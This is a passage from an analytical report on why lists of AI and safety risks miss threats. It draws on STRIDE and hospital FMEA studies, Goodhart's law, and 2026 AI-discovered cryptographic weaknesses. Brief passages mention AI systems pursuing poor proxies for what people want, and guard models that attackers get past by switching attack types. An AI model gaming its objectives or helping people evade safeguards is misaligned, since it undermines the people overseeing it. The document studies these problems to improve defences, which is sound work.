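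Professionals might do better than students. But the experts counted misses against a catalogue of known threats, so they couldn't count a missed danger that nobody had listed. Analysts may find an even smaller share of the dangers in new kinds of AI system, where more of them are unlisted.

A longer list isn't necessarily more complete. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) compared two teams in industry. One used STRIDE and documented 27 threats, while the other used a variant that concentrates on the biggest risks and documented 13. Neither reported a wrong threat, but 15 of the STRIDE team's 27 contained too little information to judge. That left 12 correct threats on the longer list and 13 on the shorter one.

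Switching to another version of a checklist may not help much either. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) had 45 students apply STRIDE either to each part of a system or to each interaction between parts. They found no significant difference in how fast the students worked or how often they were right, but couldn't show that the versions were equivalent. The original experiment had found a difference in the share of threats that teams found, so the choice of version may still matter. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) describes an experiment to test whether diagrams and language models help people judge if a listed threat is real.

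Failure mode and effects analysis has a similar problem. In 2009 Shebl and colleagues had two teams, from two hospitals in the same English health trust, analyse how staff use the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. According to Westgard QC's *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, each team listed about 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. The teams' risk priority numbers added up to 1,165 and 4,518. A hospital would have spent its money differently depending on which team's analysis it followed.

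The ecologists' formula for two independent lists estimates 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147, possible failures. The two lists together contained 83, which is 56% of that. A later study, *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012), allows a rough check. It compared the lists with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years, and 13 (59%) were of a kind that the teams had listed. The close match is partly luck, since 22 incidents is a small sample and common failures count more than once. Seven of the nine other incidents were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed.

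Two teams can also find similar numbers of failures but list different ones. In *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, a study at a hospital in Sri Lanka, two teams found 48 and 42 ways in which dispensing could fail. The first team found 14 failures at the step where the pharmacist hands over the medicine with spoken instructions, and the second found 6. For selecting the packets, the first team found 5 and the second found 12.

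Some evidence supports two remedies. Checking the lists against incident reports exposed the omitted doses, and showing them to a doctor from outside the teams exposed missing checks for allergies, weight and age. Shebl and colleagues didn't measure whether either remedy made patients safer.

Both checks have limits, because incident reports can't reveal a catastrophe that has never happened and outside reviewers are hard to recruit. Shebl and colleagues contacted 56 staff, and three commented. Even the basic analysis takes more time than many hospitals have. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff caring for children and adolescents proposed 19 topics in six months, completed eight analyses and dropped seven for lack of time.

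### When the list becomes a target

Bales quotes a version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Bales is writing about AI systems that pursue poor substitutes for what people want, but the law applies to lists of risks too. If a regulator counts how many listed risks a company's framework covers, the company can raise its score by adding a paragraph on each missing risk, which takes much less work than building a safeguard.

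Companies may also try to change the list. Kasirzadeh warns that a company could argue for raising the death toll that defines a catastrophe, so that its system falls into a lower risk class and needs fewer safeguards.

Relying on the list can overstate how much a safeguard reduces risk, because attackers can switch to routes that aren't listed. Suppose attacks succeed 30% of the time by a listed route and 20% of the time by an unlisted one, so attackers use the listed route. A company then adds safeguards that cut the listed route's success rate to 5%. Judged by the list, the risk has fallen by five-sixths. But attackers switch to the unlisted route and succeed 20% of the time, so the risk has fallen by only a third.

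The evidence for this switch in AI is mostly indirect. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, a guard model that stopped nearly all attacks of one kind let through a much larger share of another kind. This shows that switching methods can help an attacker, but it doesn't show that real attackers consult lists of AI risks before choosing a method.

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, a February 2026 overview by the Frontier Model Forum, shows where an attacker might look for gaps. It finds that companies' thresholds mostly concern help for people with little expertise, the discovery of unknown software flaws, and attacks that run without human involvement. The frameworks generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-funded attackers, although these may be able to do the most harm. The Forum, whose members are AI companies, suggests that such attackers may gain less from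 AI at first.

One remedy is to keep some tests secret. Another is to ask a team that hasn't seen the list to cause a given harm by any route it can find. In Chen and colleagues' work, training methods that AI agents developed against a single test didn't generalize to others, which gives some support to keeping tests secret. For catalogues of scenarios, both remedies are still proposals.

### How quickly a ranking ages

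On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing a bug in a program won't remove them. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newest standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected.

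This makes a good test of how well existing lists anticipated a new danger:

| List | Did it include AI-discovered weaknesses in cryptography? |
|---|---|
| MIT domain taxonomy | Only as part of a broad subdomain for cyberattacks and weapons |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Only by implication, under inventing new kinds of cyberattack |
| Cyber thresholds of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as the Forum quoted them in February 2026 | Not by name |
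| OECD's incident monitor, July 2026 | Yes, as a hazard |

The OECD entries followed a public warning. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The model needed about 60 hours to find the attack, after experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. For the smallest key size, the attack cut the work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The model also improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected systems in use.

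The OECD recorded these findings as a hazard in two entries, *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) and *AI System 'Mythos' Uncovers Vulnerabilities in Encryption Standards, Raising Security Concerns* (2026). The second entry, in text marked as AI-generated, identified a credible risk that future AI systems could break important encryption standards. In September, AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) warned that AI-powered mathematics might break the encryption behind web browsing and messaging.

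At least one public catalogue had a specific entry more than four months before the joint statement, but that entry recorded a discovery someone had already made. The earlier lists described the danger too broadly to lead anyone to test models on the mathematics of encryption.

Being on the list also doesn't guarantee a threat high priority. Both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems to the new standards several years from now, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. The Delphi panel gave its ratings in autumn 2025, before any of these discoveries, so its ranking can't reflect them.

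A review published in March 2026 shows how a low ranking can go out of date. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) reported that language models had a 0% success rate against properly implemented modern encryption, based on a test of 18 models that included the by then outdated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The July attacks didn't contradict this figure, since HAWK wasn't in use and the version of AES was weakened. The review's mistake was to attribute the models' failure to the basic design of neural networks, and to conclude that larger models and more training data wouldn't overcome it. Four months later, a newer model was finding flaws that human experts had missed.

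An entry that assumes AI cannot do something should name the models that failed and the test they took. Editors can then review the entry when a new model passes, instead of waiting for a fixed date. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) offers such a test for cryptography. An AI agent studies an encryption scheme and writes an attack, and software then reruns the attack with fresh random values to check that it works. Frequent testing is justified because one successful attack on a basic method breaks every system that uses it and may expose old messages.

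The Frontier Model Forum also recommends updating threat models continuously, but nobody has shown how often is enough. Editors could find out by saving a dated copy of their list and counting how many incidents from the next six months match an entry. Shebl and colleagues ran a similar check on the hospital lists using past incidents.

### Who writes the list

A list reflects the position of the people who write it. When OpenAI wrote its second framework to meet legal requirements, it lowered its threshold for severe harm from thousands of deaths to 50 and added loss of control and manipulation to its list of risks. The company and its models were the same, but lawmakers influenced the second list.

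Lawmakers also overlook some risks. Hung and colleagues examined US federal documents and found that far more mention the security of AI systems than power centralization, which the Delphi panel ranked among the most severe risks. Governments may have less reason to write about concentrated power when they would be the ones to hold it.

People affected by AI rarely qualify to help write the list. The Delphi panel considered users and the public the most vulnerable to AI risks, but only people with relevant work or research experience could join it. A patient who missed a transplant because of a faulty kidney formula wouldn't qualify on that experience alone. A patients' group might rank such formulas first, while call-centre workers might rank job losses first. Both harms can occur without a single incident that kills 50 people, so a list that requires such an incident could omit them.

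Kasirzadeh argues that setting a threshold in deaths or dollars is partly a question of who has the authority to put a value on human life. To address this, Kasirzadeh proposes international working groups that include AI researchers, ethicists, economists and policymakers. Most of these members would still be specialists, whereas a hospital team that analysed how staff gave a chemotherapy drug to children also included a patient's parent.

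Companies, regulators and affected people could also write separate lists before seeing one another's. Comparing the lists would show which risks only one group had noticed. Publishing the groups' rankings side by side, rather than averaging them, would show where they disagree about what matters. Nobody has yet tested this on a catalogue of AI risks.

### How much detail to publish

The more exactly an entry describes an attack, the more it helps both defenders and attackers. Catalogues can reduce the danger by leaving out some details. Cisco's framework omits attackers' exact procedures from its numbered list because they change too quickly, which also gives attackers less to copy. OpenAI's biological threshold refers to "known" threats without naming a pathogen.

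The two announcements about cryptography show how the right level depends on what is at stake:

| | July 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it affect systems in use? | No | Yes, but with no immediate threat |
| Affected methods | Named | Not named |
| How the attack works | Full papers | Withheld |
| What defenders should do | Change nothing in systems now in use | Move to the newer standards |

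Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it in late July, along with some of the model's reasoning about AES. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to their findings and withheld the methods and exact discovery dates, but they still told the public that the hazard exists, what it doesn't affect and which safeguard to use. A public catalogue entry could contain the same information, with the attack steps in a restricted version for people who need them.

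Withholding detail has drawbacks. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that mixed messages in the days before the joint statement made it hard even for cybersecurity experts to judge how serious the threat was. Cryptocurrency prices plunged. Secrecy also leaves fewer people to check a finding, and checking can be slow. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack on weakened AES was correct.

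Secrecy probably doesn't last long. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so a third developer may well find them too, especially now that it knows they exist. Restricting detail mainly gives defenders time. Security researchers have long warned the affected people first and published later, as Anthropic did with HAWK, but splitting catalogue entries into public and restricted versions is only a proposal. Editors who try it should set a date for reconsidering each restriction, tied to progress on the safeguard. For the weaknesses in cryptography, that could be when most important systems have moved to the new standards.
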